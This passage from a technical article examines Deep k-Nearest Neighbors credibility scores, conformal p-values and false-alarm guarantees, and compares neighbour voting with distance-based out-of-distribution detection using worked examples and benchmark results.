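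A reasonably accurate network should have few such calibration examples, which probably explains why Papernot and McDaniel measured high confidence on a large majority of their inputs. Credibility varied much more, and they based their evaluation on it.

### What the sum leaves out

Papernot and McDaniel hoped that a mismatch between early and late layers would reveal adversarial images. Input B has such a mismatch: its neighbours are all cats at the first layer and mostly dogs afterwards. Compare it with input D, whose neighbours are mixed at every layer:

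| Layer | Input B | Input D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 cat | 2 dog, 2 cat, 1 fox |
| 2 | 3 dog, 2 fox | 2 dog, 2 cat, 1 fox |
| 3 | 4 dog, 1 fox | 3 dog, 1 cat, 1 fox |
| Total | 7 dog, 5 cat, 3 fox | 7 dog, 5 cat, 3 fox |

The totals are identical, so the p-values are too. DkNN classifies both inputs as "dog" with a credibility of 0.1 and a confidence of 1. Reversing the order of input B's layers, so that its neighbours start as dogs and end as cats, would give the same result.

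Papernot and Frosst write that credibility forces inputs to be as consistent across the network as the calibration data. This is true of the total number of neighbours whose labels differ from the candidate label, but DkNN does not check where in the network those neighbours occur. If all the neighbours at one layer are cats and all those at another are dogs, every label has at least $k$ votes against it, so disagreement between layers does add to the total. But the same number of stray votes scattered over the network counts just as much.

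A single layer also has less effect on the score as the network gets deeper. In the four-layer MNIST network with k = 75, a layer whose neighbours all disagree with the prediction contributes 75 of the 300 votes, or 25%. With 50 layers it would contribute 75 of 3,750, or 2%. Unusual disagreement at an early layer is also harder to detect if ordinary inputs have mixed neighbours there, as CIFAR-10 photographs probably do, because the calibration scores then include similar disagreement.

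A pooled count is simple, has no layer weights to tune, and can't be dominated by a single noisy layer. But a method meant to detect a change of class on the way through the network should probably record where the change happens. The scio implementation can score each layer separately and then combine the scores, by default as a mean, which still ignores the order of the layers. *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) computes a separate statistic at each layer. It also points out that DkNN divides the neighbours only into those for and against a label, and so ignores how the votes against it are distributed among the other classes. *p-DkNN* (Dziedzic, Rabanser and colleagues, 2022), a later replacement that Papernot himself co-wrote, calls the original uncertainty estimate not statistically well-founded.

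### Steps, ties and the add-one correction

With $n$ calibration examples, p-values move in steps of $1/n$. For 750 examples the step is 0.0013, which is fine enough for most purposes but coarse at the low end, where decisions are made. An input has a credibility of at least 0.01 if eight or more calibration examples are at least as strange, so the eighth-highest calibration score alone sets the cutoff. That score varies with the random choice of calibration examples. If exactly 1% of ordinary images had more than some number of dissenting neighbours, a random sample of 750 would typically include five to ten of them.

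The p-value moves in much larger steps if an input is compared only with calibration examples of the candidate class. The scio implementation has this option, which makes sense when some classes are harder than others. But with 850 calibration examples and 43 kinds of traffic sign, there are only about 20 examples per class. The step is then about 0.05, so a threshold of 0.01 can only separate a p-value of 0 from the rest.

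Ties among the calibration scores create larger gaps. In the worked example, four of the ten calibration examples have a nonconformity of 0. An input with no dissenting neighbours has a credibility of 1, an input with one has 0.6, and no value in between is possible. This gap equals the share of calibration examples whose neighbours are unanimous, so it is widest on easy datasets. If that share were 90%, a single dissenting vote out of 300 would lower the credibility from 1 to 0.1 or less, and one wrong neighbour from an approximate search could cause this.

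When scores tie, the p-value also depends on whether equal scores count. Papernot and McDaniel's formula includes them, but Papernot and Frosst describe counting only the calibration examples with a larger nonconformity. Under that rule, an input with unanimous neighbours would have a credibility of 0.6 in the worked example and 0.1 on the easy dataset, where almost every ordinary input would look suspicious.

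Gammerman and Vovk give a smoothed p-value that breaks ties at random. It is the number of calibration scores above the new input's, plus the number of equal scores (including the new input's own) multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1, all divided by $n + 1$. In the worked example, an input with unanimous neighbours has six scores above its own and five equal to it, so its smoothed p-value falls between 0.55 and 1. This fills the gap, but the same photograph could pass a threshold one time and fail it the next.

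Counting the new input among the scores is standard in conformal prediction even without smoothing. Both Papadopoulos and Angelopoulos and colleagues define the p-value for split conformal prediction as

$$p_j(x) = \frac{1 + |\{\alpha \in A : \alpha \geq \alpha(x, j)\}|}{n + 1}$$

Papernot and McDaniel's formula omits the 1 added to the numerator and the 1 added to the denominator, so it can produce a p-value of 0. That is too low, because even an ordinary input will sometimes be the strangest of the $n + 1$ examples by chance. The conformal guarantee, which the next section covers, requires adding them. With 750 calibration examples, this correction raises a p-value by at most 0.0013, so it would hardly have affected the 2018 results.

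With ten calibration examples the difference is large. Input A's credibility rises from 0.6 to 0.64, B's from 0.1 to 0.18 and C's from 0 to 0.09. Every possible input, even C, would then pass a 5% threshold, because no p-value can be lower than 1/11. If a p-value equal to the threshold is flagged, a 5% threshold needs at least 19 calibration examples to flag anything, and a 1% threshold needs 99. Papadopoulos therefore uses calibration sets of 99, 199, 299 and so on, for which 1% is always a whole multiple of the smallest possible p-value.

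## What the conformal guarantee covers

The conformal guarantee limits false alarms. If new inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration examples, DkNN can flag only a small, known share of them, regardless of the network's quality. The guarantee doesn't cover how often predictions are right or how many unfamiliar or adversarial inputs the score will flag.

### Why the true label rarely has a low p-value

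The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that reordering the calibration examples and the new example would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one source satisfy this assumption, but it fails if, for example, the calibration photographs were taken in summer and the new one in winter.

The network and the stored training examples stay fixed after training, and DkNN computes every nonconformity score with the same formula, so exchangeable examples have exchangeable scores. Let $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_n$ be the calibration scores and $\alpha_{n+1}$ the new input's score for its true label. With the add-one correction, the true label's p-value is $r/(n+1)$, where $r$ is the number of scores among $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_{n+1}$ that are at least $\alpha_{n+1}$.

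Choose a threshold $\varepsilon$ and let $m$ be $\varepsilon(n+1)$ rounded down. The p-value is at most $\varepsilon$ only if $r \leq m$. No more than $m$ of the $n+1$ scores can meet this condition, because the lowest score that meets it has all the others at or above it. Under exchangeability, the new example is as likely as any other to be one of them, so

$$P(p_{\text{true}} \leq \varepsilon) \leq \frac{m}{n+1} \leq \varepsilon$$

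With 19 calibration examples, for instance, the true label's p-value falls to the 5% threshold only if the new input is stranger than all 19. The chance that it is the strangest of the 20 is 1 in 20.

Small decisions can break the assumption. MNIST's test file lists its cleaner digits first, so calibrating on the first 750 images would make too many of the later ones look strange. Using the calibration images to choose k also breaks the assumption, though probably only slightly. In *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, Lee, Park and Kang (2026) bound how much such violations can raise the false-alarm rate. The bound depends on the largest gap, at any cutoff among the strangest scores, between the share of new ordinary inputs beyond the cutoff and the share of calibration examples beyond it. If that gap is 3 percentage points, the false-alarm rate at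 a threshold of 10% is at most 13%.

### From the true label to false alarms

Credibility is the largest p-value over all labels, so it can't be smaller than the true label's p-value, even though the true label is unknown. The probability that credibility is at most $\varepsilon$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon$, a bound that Gammerman and Vovk state for conformal prediction in general.

The 2018 formula omits the add-one correction, which shifts the bound slightly. With 750 calibration examples, a credibility of 0.1 or less means that at most 75 calibration scores are as large as the new input's score. Since $r$ also counts the new input, it is at most 76, so DkNN flags at most 76/751 of clean inputs on average, or 10.12%. If it flags only inputs with credibility below 0.1, the limit is 75/751, or 9.99%.

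The actual rate can be much lower, partly because ties raise p-values. Smoothed p-values remove this effect and make the true label's error probability exactly $\varepsilon$, as *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) notes.

The other reason is that DkNN misclassifies some inputs, including 9.1% of SVHN images. A true label that loses the vote has at most half of the votes, so its p-value is usually very low, and these images alone could account for most of the 10% that the bound allows. But DkNN flags them only if the wrong label that won also has weak support. At a threshold of 0.1, DkNN could therefore flag anywhere from roughly 1% to 10% of clean SVHN images.

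### One calibration set, many classes

The bound holds on average over calibration sets as well as inputs. An operator usually has only one calibration set, and an unlucky one produces too many false alarms for as long as it stays in use. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) describes how much the false-alarm rate varies between calibration sets. For scores without ties, the rate follows a Beta$(m, n+1-m)$ distribution, whose mean is $m/(n+1)$ and whose relative spread shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\varepsilon}$.

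With DkNN's 750 calibration examples and a threshold of 0.1, about 95% of calibration sets would give a false-alarm rate between 8% and 12% on clean inputs. At a threshold of 0.01, the range is about 0.5% to 1.9%, so an operator who expects one false alarm per 100 clean inputs may get nearly two. Ties and misclassified inputs can only lower these rates.

Bates and colleagues also adjust the p-values so that, for a chosen share of calibration sets, the bound holds at every threshold at once. The adjustment makes outliers harder to detect. With 1,000 calibration examples and a share of 90%, it raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. An operator who needs only one threshold can lower that threshold instead. With 750 examples, a threshold of 0.08 keeps the false-alarm rate below 10% for about 96% of calibration sets.

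The bound also applies only to the false-alarm rate over all classes combined. If all ten digits are equally common, DkNN could flag every 8 and nothing else, and its false-alarm rate would still be 10%. Less extreme imbalances are likely whenever some classes are harder than others, because ordinary members of the harder classes have more neighbours with different labels.

Lee and colleagues simulate the detection of unknown objects in photographs to show the harm uneven false alarms can do. Unknown objects are as easy to separate from known ones among small objects as among large ones, but small objects have higher scores overall. A single threshold that flags 5% of the known objects flags about 10% of the small known objects and none of the large ones, and it misses every large unknown object. Ranking each object only against others of its size evens out the false alarms and raises the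 AUROC from 71% to 92%.

The class-by-class comparison in scio does something similar for DkNN. The rank argument then applies to each class separately, but the p-values are coarser.

### Two meanings of "calibrated"

Papernot and McDaniel describe credibility as well calibrated, a term with two meanings. In conformal prediction, Gammerman and Vovk call a predictor conservatively well calibrated if its long-run error rate at level $\varepsilon$ does not exceed $\varepsilon$. In most other work on classifiers, a calibrated score equals the probability of being correct, so 70% of predictions with a score of 0.7 are right. Conformal prediction bounds DkNN's false-alarm rate, but it does not turn credibility into a probability of being correct.

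In 2018, Papernot and McDaniel nevertheless evaluated credibility as if it were the probability that a prediction is correct. They drew reliability diagrams for clean test images from their three datasets. A reliability diagram groups inputs by score and plots the accuracy in each group. If the score equals the probability of being correct, predictions with scores between 0.6 and 0.7 are right about 65% of the time, and the bars follow the diagonal.

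In the reliability diagrams, softmax confidence looked closer to the diagonal than credibility did. Papernot and McDaniel acknowledged this but argued that the distribution of the scores matters too. Softmax confidence was above 0.8 for almost all test images, while credibility scores covered the whole range on datasets such as SVHN, which has more hard-to-classify images. They argued that this spread helps with unfamiliar and adversarial inputs.

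Their reply does not make credibility a probability of being correct. Scores on the diagonal of a reliability diagram must average to the classifier's accuracy. DkNN classified 99.1% of MNIST images correctly, so its scores would have to average 0.991. Without ties, the true label's p-values average about 0.5 on ordinary inputs. Credibility is nearly always the true label's p-value when a classifier is this accurate, so it would also average about 0.5. On the diagonal, that average would mean that half of the predictions were wrong. For an accurate classifier, credibility could match the probability of being correct only if ties gave most images a credibility close to 1.

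Spread-out scores are also not useful in themselves, since random numbers between 0 and 1 are spread out too. A useful score has to be low for inputs whose predictions shouldn't be trusted, and a reliability diagram for clean images can show this only for ordinary mistakes.

Papernot and McDaniel also used credibility to look for labeling errors in the datasets. They searched the test sets for images that DkNN labeled differently from the dataset, with high credibility. Their examples include an MNIST 4 labeled "9" and an SVHN 5 labeled "1". Others are ambiguous, such as a digit that looks like a 5 corrected to a 0. They found no wrong labels in GTSRB. These examples suggest that high credibility is informative, but Papernot and McDaniel don't report how many errors they found or compare their search with one based on softmax confidence.

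Conformal confidence is not a probability of being correct either, although Papernot and McDaniel explain it in terms of the probability that a label other than the predicted one is true. In the earlier worked example, input C had a confidence of 1 even though no label had any support.

### Outliers that pass

The proof of the false-alarm bound uses no property of the neighbours, so the bound holds for useless scores as well as good ones. At a threshold of 0.1, a score drawn at random, independently of the input, would flag 10% of clean inputs and 10% of outliers. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which presents software for tests of this kind, describes the guarantee as largely independent of the scoring model. The guarantee is therefore easy to apply, but it is not evidence that a score can detect outliers.

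In hypothesis testing, power is the probability of detecting a real outlier. Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, point out that controlling false alarms often results in low power, because some outliers do not look strange enough. The problem also arises in methods that do not use neighbour votes. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* warns that softmax-based conformal methods can leave misleadingly few candidate labels for an unfamiliar input.

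Dziedzic and colleagues constructed a simple case in which DkNN had no power to detect unfamiliar points. They trained a small network on three round clusters of points in a plane, centred at (3, 3), (13, 3) and (5, 7), and tested it on a new cluster at (23, 3). With the threshold set to accept 96.5% of ordinary points, DkNN accepted every point in the new cluster. The nearest training points probably all belonged to the cluster at (13, 3), which would make the vote unanimous.

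### Is the uncertainty estimate statistically sound?

Dziedzic and colleagues object that DkNN's uncertainty estimate is not statistically well-founded, and say their own method, p-DkNN, computes proper p-values. The rank argument answers part of this objection. A p-value is proper if, whenever the null hypothesis (the default assumption under test) is true, the p-value is at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $\varepsilon$. DkNN's null hypothesis is that the new input, with its true label, is exchangeable with the calibration examples. With the add-one correction, DkNN's p-values are proper for any calibration set size and any data distribution.

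The objection is stronger when applied to the choice of null hypothesis. DkNN's null hypothesis is that an input is ordinary, and it flags the input only if there is evidence against this, so its guarantee limits how often it flags ordinary inputs. Dziedzic and colleagues instead take as their null hypothesis that the classifier should abstain, and the error they want to limit is accepting an outlier. They compare this to diagnosing a tumour, where mistaking a malignant one for a benign one is far worse than the reverse. In applications like that, DkNN's guarantee limits the less dangerous error, flagging an ordinary input.

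Reversing the null hypothesis does not give a general limit on how many outliers are accepted. Outliers can come from a source whose images are almost identical to familiar ones, and no test that accepts most familiar inputs can reject most of these outliers. p-DkNN tests whether one class is significantly closer to the input than the others, which can also be true of an outlier. When set to accept 95.6% of handwritten digits, it accepted 18.2% of letters. A strict version rejected 10% of clean MNIST images, about as many as DkNN's bound allows at a threshold of 0.1.

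Contrary to the objection, DkNN's p-values are therefore proper, apart from the missing correction. But the objection is right that DkNN has no statistical control over the outliers it accepts. It also applies to any interpretation of credibility as the probability that a prediction is correct.

### Testing many inputs

Most flagged inputs can be ordinary even when the false-alarm rate is low. If one input in 1,000 is an outlier and DkNN catches every outlier at a threshold of 0.1, it may also flag about 100 ordinary inputs for each one. Bates and colleagues therefore study the false discovery rate, the expected share of ordinary inputs among those flagged.

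The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a standard way to keep this rate below a chosen level $q$. It sorts the p-values of $m$ test inputs, finds the largest $i$ for which the $i$-th smallest p-value is at most $iq/m$, and flags the inputs with the $i$ smallest p-values. Conformal p-values are not independent, because an unusual calibration set shifts all of them in the same direction. Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure still keeps the rate below $q$ on average, for scores without ties. But the same dependence invalidates Fisher's test, which combines many p-values to decide whether a batch contains any outliers. With three times as many test inputs as calibration examples, its nominal error rate of 5% becomes about 20.5%.

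DkNN could fit a conformal framework that scores every example without using its label. It would need to score calibration examples as it scores test inputs, by counting the neighbours that disagree with the predicted label rather than the true label. The calibration examples would then need no labels, and misclassified inputs would no longer lower the false-alarm rate below the threshold.

The add-one correction makes little difference for one input but is essential here. With 750 calibration examples, 1,000 clean test inputs and no ties, the probability that at least one test input is stranger than every calibration example is 1,000/1,750, or 57%. The 2018 formula gives such an input a credibility of 0, so the procedure flags it at any level. With the correction, no p-value can be lower than 1/751, so at $q$ = 10% the procedure flags either nothing or at least 14 inputs. To flag a single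 outlier among 1,000 inputs, DkNN would need about 10,000 calibration examples.

*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) extends this approach with upper limits on the share of false discoveries that hold for many thresholds at once, so an operator can look at the results before choosing a threshold.

### Shifted and attacked inputs

Conformal methods can correct for some changes in the data. If winter photographs become more common, for example, calibration can give more weight to the winter photographs in the calibration set. *ConfHit* (2026) describes weighted p-values for cases where the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and labels does not. Computing them requires knowing how much more or less common each kind of input has become, which usually has to be estimated.

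When an attacker studies the model and then alters an image, the altered image is not exchangeable with the clean calibration images. Its true label can therefore have a low p-value far more often than the threshold allows. Even for clean inputs, the guarantee does not limit how high a wrong label's p-value can be, so an attack that gives a wrong label high credibility does not contradict it.

Most work on conformal prediction under attack concerns prediction sets. The prediction set at level $\varepsilon$ contains every label with a p-value above $\varepsilon$. For exchangeable inputs, the probability that it includes the true label, called coverage, is at least $1-\varepsilon$. The set is empty exactly when credibility is at most $\varepsilon$. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* gives the example of a plant with p-values of 0.08 and 0.04 for two species. The set is empty at $\varepsilon$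 = 0.1, contains one species at 0.05 and both at 0.03.

Standard attacks can substantially reduce coverage, according to work reviewed in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025). Robust methods restore it for perturbations up to a fixed size, usually by an argument set out in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025). The system never sees the original, clean image, but that image is exchangeable with the calibration data, so its ordinary prediction set would probably include the true label. If the attack can change a label's score by at most a known amount, loosening the threshold by that amount keeps the label in the set for the attacked image.

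*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) surveys several ways to bound this change. Randomised smoothing averages a model's output over noisy copies of the input, so that the output changes only slowly. Lipschitz-bounded networks have a built-in limit on how fast their output can change. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) also uses these networks to calculate how far the coverage of ordinary prediction sets can fall, for attacks of every size.

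Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, instead attack both the calibration and test images. If the attacks on both are equally strong, the examples are exchangeable again. If the strength at test time is unknown, coverage can still stay within a band, such as 87% to 93% for a target of 90%, over a range of attack strengths. Stronger attacks during calibration move this range of strengths upwards but do not widen it.

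Applying such methods to DkNN would be awkward. A tiny perturbation can replace one neighbour with another, so the vote count changes in jumps and has no Lipschitz bound. Randomised smoothing could handle the jumps, but it would typically require a neighbour search for each of many noisy copies of the input. The result would also detect attacks poorly if it relied on low credibility. Loosening the threshold enlarges the prediction sets, so fewer are empty and DkNN would flag fewer inputs. It would have to use sets with several labels as the warning instead.

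*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) offers a guarantee closer to what DkNN's users need. Its method approves or rejects each prediction and limits how often an attack changes a prediction that the method then approves. On ImageNet, with this limit set at 5% of inputs and perturbations of length up to 0.14, it approved 56% of inputs using one run of the network per check. A standard smoothing method approved 70% but needed 1,950 runs. Both needed another 50 runs to choose the label. The new method's guarantee is again an average over inputs and calibration sets, so it can fail more often for a particular class, whereas the smoothing method's guarantee holds for each input.

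## Out-of-distribution images

The conformal bound limits how many familiar images DkNN flags, but only experiments can show how many unfamiliar ones it catches. Papernot and McDaniel ran four such experiments in 2018, two with their MNIST network and two with their SVHN network.

### The 2018 experiments

Each network received two sets of unfamiliar images. The first came from another dataset, which was NotMNIST (the letters A to J in computer fonts) for the MNIST network and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) for the SVHN network. These images had the same format as the training images but belonged to none of the same classes. The second set was the network's own test digits, rotated by 45 degrees. Networks classify rotated images poorly unless they have trained on rotated examples.

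| Network | Unfamiliar images | Mean softmax confidence | Mean credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | NotMNIST letters | 33% | 6% |
| MNIST | Rotated digits | 31% | 9% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 52% | 15% |
| SVHN | Rotated digits | 33% | 18% |

Credibility was lower than softmax confidence in all four cases, and Papernot and McDaniel concluded that it is better calibrated on outliers. They say in their introduction that credibility on such inputs is below 10%, but this is true only for MNIST.

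The softmax figures depend heavily on the network. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit network had an average softmax confidence of 92% on letters in computer typefaces, compared with 33% in this table.

The credibility figures also depend on the network, because its mistakes on calibration images limit how low credibility can fall. DkNN misclassifies about 9% of SVHN images, and the nonconformity of their true labels is at least half of the votes. If the winning label for an unfamiliar image has at least half of the votes, about 9% of the calibration scores are at least as high as the image's nonconformity, so its credibility can't fall much below 0.09. On MNIST the limit is about 0.01. This probably explains part of the difference in credibility between the two networks.

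Wrong labels in the calibration set have the same effect. Papernot and McDaniel found mislabelled test images, including two from SVHN that were labelled with a digit cut off at the left edge instead of the digit in the centre. The calibration images came from the same test sets, so some of them may be mislabelled too. Nearly all the neighbours of such an image disagree with its recorded label. If 1% of the calibration labels were wrong in this way, almost every outlier would have a credibility of at least 0.01.

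It is also debatable whether a detector should flag rotated digits at all. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for detectors of unfamiliar images, includes a setting in which a detector should accept a blurry photograph of a dog because "dog" is one of the classes. By that standard, low credibility on a rotated 3 is an error if DkNN still classifies it as a 3. The 2018 averages combine the rotated digits that DkNN classified correctly with those it got wrong.

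### Comparing detectors at the same acceptance rate

The averages don't show which score is the better detector, because the two scores have different scales. Credibility is lower even on clean test images, where it averages about 0.5 if there are few ties, while softmax confidence was above 0.8 for almost all of them. Squaring the softmax confidence would also lower its averages, without changing the order of any two images.

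A fair comparison sets each detector's threshold so that both accept the same share of familiar images, and then counts the unfamiliar images that pass. Here are some invented scores for ten familiar and five unfamiliar images:

| Score | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.62, 0.91, 0.94, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98, 0.98, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.65, 0.85 |
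| Credibility | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.90, 1.00 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.15, 0.20 |

When the thresholds are set to accept nine of the ten familiar images, softmax confidence accepts none of the five unfamiliar images and credibility accepts two. These thresholds are 0.91 for softmax confidence and 0.10 for credibility. Credibility looks much better if only the unfamiliar images are compared, because they average 0.10 on credibility and 0.57 on softmax confidence. With a threshold of 0.5 for both scores, credibility accepts no unfamiliar images and softmax confidence accepts three, but credibility also rejects half of the familiar images, while softmax confidence rejects none.

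The 2018 averages give rough upper limits on how many unfamiliar images each method accepts, because the share of non-negative scores at or above a threshold can't exceed the average divided by the threshold. At a credibility threshold of 0.1, DkNN accepts about 90% or more of familiar images and at most 0.06/0.1 = 60% of the letters. A softmax threshold of 0.8 accepts almost all familiar images and at most 0.33/0.8 = 41% of the letters. For the CIFAR-10 images, the softmax limit is 65%, and the calculation gives no useful limit for credibility because its average is above the threshold. The true shares could be far below these limits, but the averages alone do not show an advantage for DkNN.

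Papernot and Frosst give more detail with a histogram of the scores in bins 0.1 wide, and they describe credibility as low for all the letters. Probably far fewer than 60% of the letters would pass a threshold of 0.1. But accepting 95% of familiar MNIST images would require a threshold of roughly 0.05, which is in the middle of the lowest bin, so the histogram can't show how many letters would pass.

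Researchers usually set the detector to accept 95% of familiar inputs, and they call the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass FPR95. (Zhang and colleagues count unfamiliar inputs as the positives, so in their benchmark FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones.) Conformal calibration gives no advantage in this comparison, because an operator can use the same calibration images to set a softmax threshold at the value that 95% of them exceed.

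### Votes ignore distance

The vote count does not depend on how far away the neighbours are, which is a more basic problem that better calibration can't fix. Suppose a layer produces two numbers per image. The representations of 100 dog images point in evenly spaced directions between 40° and 50° from the horizontal axis, and those of 100 cat images point between 70° and 80°. DkNN uses cosine similarity, so only the directions matter. The table shows the neighbours of four new inputs for k = 75. Distances are straight-line, measured after scaling every representation to length 1.

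| Direction of the new input | Labels of the 75 neighbours | Distance to the 75th neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 45°, in the middle of the dogs | 75 dogs | 0.07 |
| 40°, at the edge of the dogs | 75 dogs | 0.13 |
| 60°, halfway between the classes | 38 of one class, 37 of the other | 0.24 |
| 5°, far from both classes | 75 dogs | 0.72 |

The vote shows that the input at 60° is unusual. The vote for the input at 5° is unanimous, just as it is for an ordinary dog, and if it were unanimous at every layer, credibility would be 1. Yet this input is more than five times as far from its 75th neighbour as a dog at the edge of its class is from its own.

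The labels of an input's neighbours estimate the class proportions around it, but not how much training data is nearby. Distance, on the other hand, can miss ambiguity. A sloppy digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 may be close to many training examples of both classes, so its distances are small even though its neighbours' labels are mixed. The vote count therefore mainly measures ambiguity, and it detects an unfamiliar input only if the input's neighbours happen to have mixed labels at enough layers. Using several layers gives DkNN more chances to find mixed labels, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

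In *Back to the Basics*, Kuan and Mueller (2022) compared a distance score with an agreement score, both computed at the last hidden layer. The distance score was an image's average distance to its ten nearest training images. The agreement score compared the network's class probabilities for the image with the average probabilities for those ten neighbours. It resembles DkNN's vote but uses predictions instead of labels. They tested two networks on six pairs of datasets.

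Distance had a higher AUROC than agreement in all 12 comparisons, by widely varying margins. For a network trained on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and tested on handwritten digits, distance scored 94.5% and agreement 76.8%. For a network of the same design trained on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and tested on CIFAR-10, both scored 80.4%. Agreement beat softmax confidence in every comparison, but never by more than 3.6 points. These results suggest that neighbour agreement may improve slightly on softmax, and that distance adds more when the unfamiliar images look very different from the training images.

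### Distance to the k-th neighbour

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, dropped the vote and used only distance, at a single layer. Their method takes the representation from the last hidden layer, divides it by its length to get $z$, and measures the distance to the k-th nearest training example $z_{(k)}$:

$$r_k(x) = \|z - z_{(k)}\|$$

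It flags an input if this distance is above a threshold, which they set so that 95% of familiar images pass.

For vectors of length 1, the distance equals $\sqrt{2 - 2\cos(u,v)}$, so DkNN's search already computes the similarities this method uses. DkNN discards them and keeps only the labels.

The distance works as a detector because it estimates how densely the training data fill the space around the input. If $n$ training examples have representations of $m$ numbers, the estimated density is

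$$\hat{p}(x) = \frac{k}{n \, c \, r_k(x)^{m-1}}$$

where $c$ is a constant. The farther one has to go to find k examples, the lower the density. Sun and colleagues proved that thresholding this distance gives the same decisions as the best possible rule based on the estimated density, provided that unfamiliar inputs are equally likely to appear anywhere that familiar ones are rare. Real unfamiliar images do not have to satisfy this assumption, and some of them land among the training representations.

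In a test on ImageNet, omitting the division by length raised the share of unfamiliar images that passed as familiar by 61 percentage points. Familiar images tend to have longer representations than unfamiliar ones, which makes the raw distances between familiar images large.

With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, 29% of unfamiliar images passed on distance and 58% on softmax confidence, averaged over five datasets. With ImageNet, the averages over four datasets were 55% and 67%. Almost all of that gap came from a dataset of textures, where 11% passed on distance and 68% on softmax confidence. Over the other three datasets, which contain plants and scenes, the averages were 69% and 67%.

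The search can be fast. *ReMaD* (2026), which proposes a different detector, argues that comparing each input with individual stored examples can require a lot of computation for large datasets. But when Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of ImageNet's training images and reduced k from 1,000 to 10, the average share of out-of-distribution images that passed stayed at about 54%. The search then added no measurable time to the 7 milliseconds that the network needed.

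Distance may be especially useful when training data are scarce. Raina and Schmah (2025) again used MNIST and NotMNIST in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, with a small network trained on at most 5,000 digits. They compared distance between the class scores (logits) with the entropy of the softmax probabilities, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes.

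| Training images | AUROC of softmax entropy | AUROC of k-th-neighbour distance |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 54% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 66% | 91% |
| 5,000 | 82% | 92% |

The gap narrowed as the training set grew, so it may be smaller for a network trained on 60,000 digits, like the one from 2018. Raina and Schmah also tried a score that uses labels as well as distances. It adds the distance to the k-th neighbour within the closest class and subtracts the average of the same distance for the other classes. With 5,000 training digits and clothing as the unfamiliar data, this raised the AUROC from 89% to 95%. Class labels can therefore improve a distance score, although labels alone work less well than distances.

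Changing how the network is trained can also help. When Sun and colleagues trained networks to pull images of the same class together, the share of unfamiliar images that passed fell to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 38% on ImageNet. Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, instead trained networks to mix the classes in their hidden layers, which gave outliers fewer neighbours from the predicted class and improved DkNN's uncertainty estimates. They measured credibility on adversarial examples. For images from other datasets, their evidence was a plot in which CIFAR-10 images clustered separately from house numbers.

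### Current benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues tested 40 methods under the same conditions, including the method of Sun and colleagues but not DkNN. The benchmark separates "near" unfamiliar images, which are harder to detect, from "far" ones. For CIFAR-10, the near images show other kinds of objects, and the far ones are digits, textures and scenes. The 2018 pairing of SVHN and CIFAR-10 would therefore count as far, at least if CIFAR-10 were the training set and SVHN supplied the unfamiliar images.

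These are the AUROCs for softmax confidence and for distance to the k-th neighbour. ImageNet-200 is a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Familiar data | Near: softmax | Near: distance | Far: softmax | Far: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% | 90.6% | 90.7% | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 80.2% | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3% | 81.6% | 90.1% | 93.2% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 71.1% | 85.2% | 90.2% |

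Distance was better on far images in all four cases, by 2 to 5 points. On near images it was clearly better only for CIFAR-10, and on the full ImageNet it was 5 points worse. This may be because near images often fall between familiar classes, where distances are fairly small but the classifier is uncertain. If so, a vote might help there, but the benchmark didn't include DkNN, so its results can't confirm this. Zhang and colleagues found no method that was best on every dataset.

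Neighbour distance is still a strong baseline. *RankOOD* (2026) compares its own method with 35 others, using the OpenOOD results for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. Among the methods that work on an ordinary trained network, neighbour distance has the highest average AUROC on far images, at 89.5%, compared with 86.2% for softmax confidence. On near images, the two are almost level, at 84.1% and 83.9%. These averages exclude the full ImageNet, where distance did worst on near images.

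Newer methods have outperformed neighbour distance in several tests. *OODD* (2025), which uses a dictionary that changes as test inputs arrive, reports an AUROC of 93.6% on far out-of-distribution images for CIFAR-100, with neighbour distance second at 82.4%. The comparison favours OODD's method because neighbour distance stays fixed after training.

Mahalanobis distance is a closer competitor, since it is also a distance computed from an ordinary network's representations. It measures how far a representation $\phi$ is from the average $\mu_c$ of each class, relative to how much the representations normally vary in that direction:

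$$d(\phi, \mu_c) = (\phi - \mu_c)^T \, \Sigma^{-1} \, (\phi - \mu_c)$$

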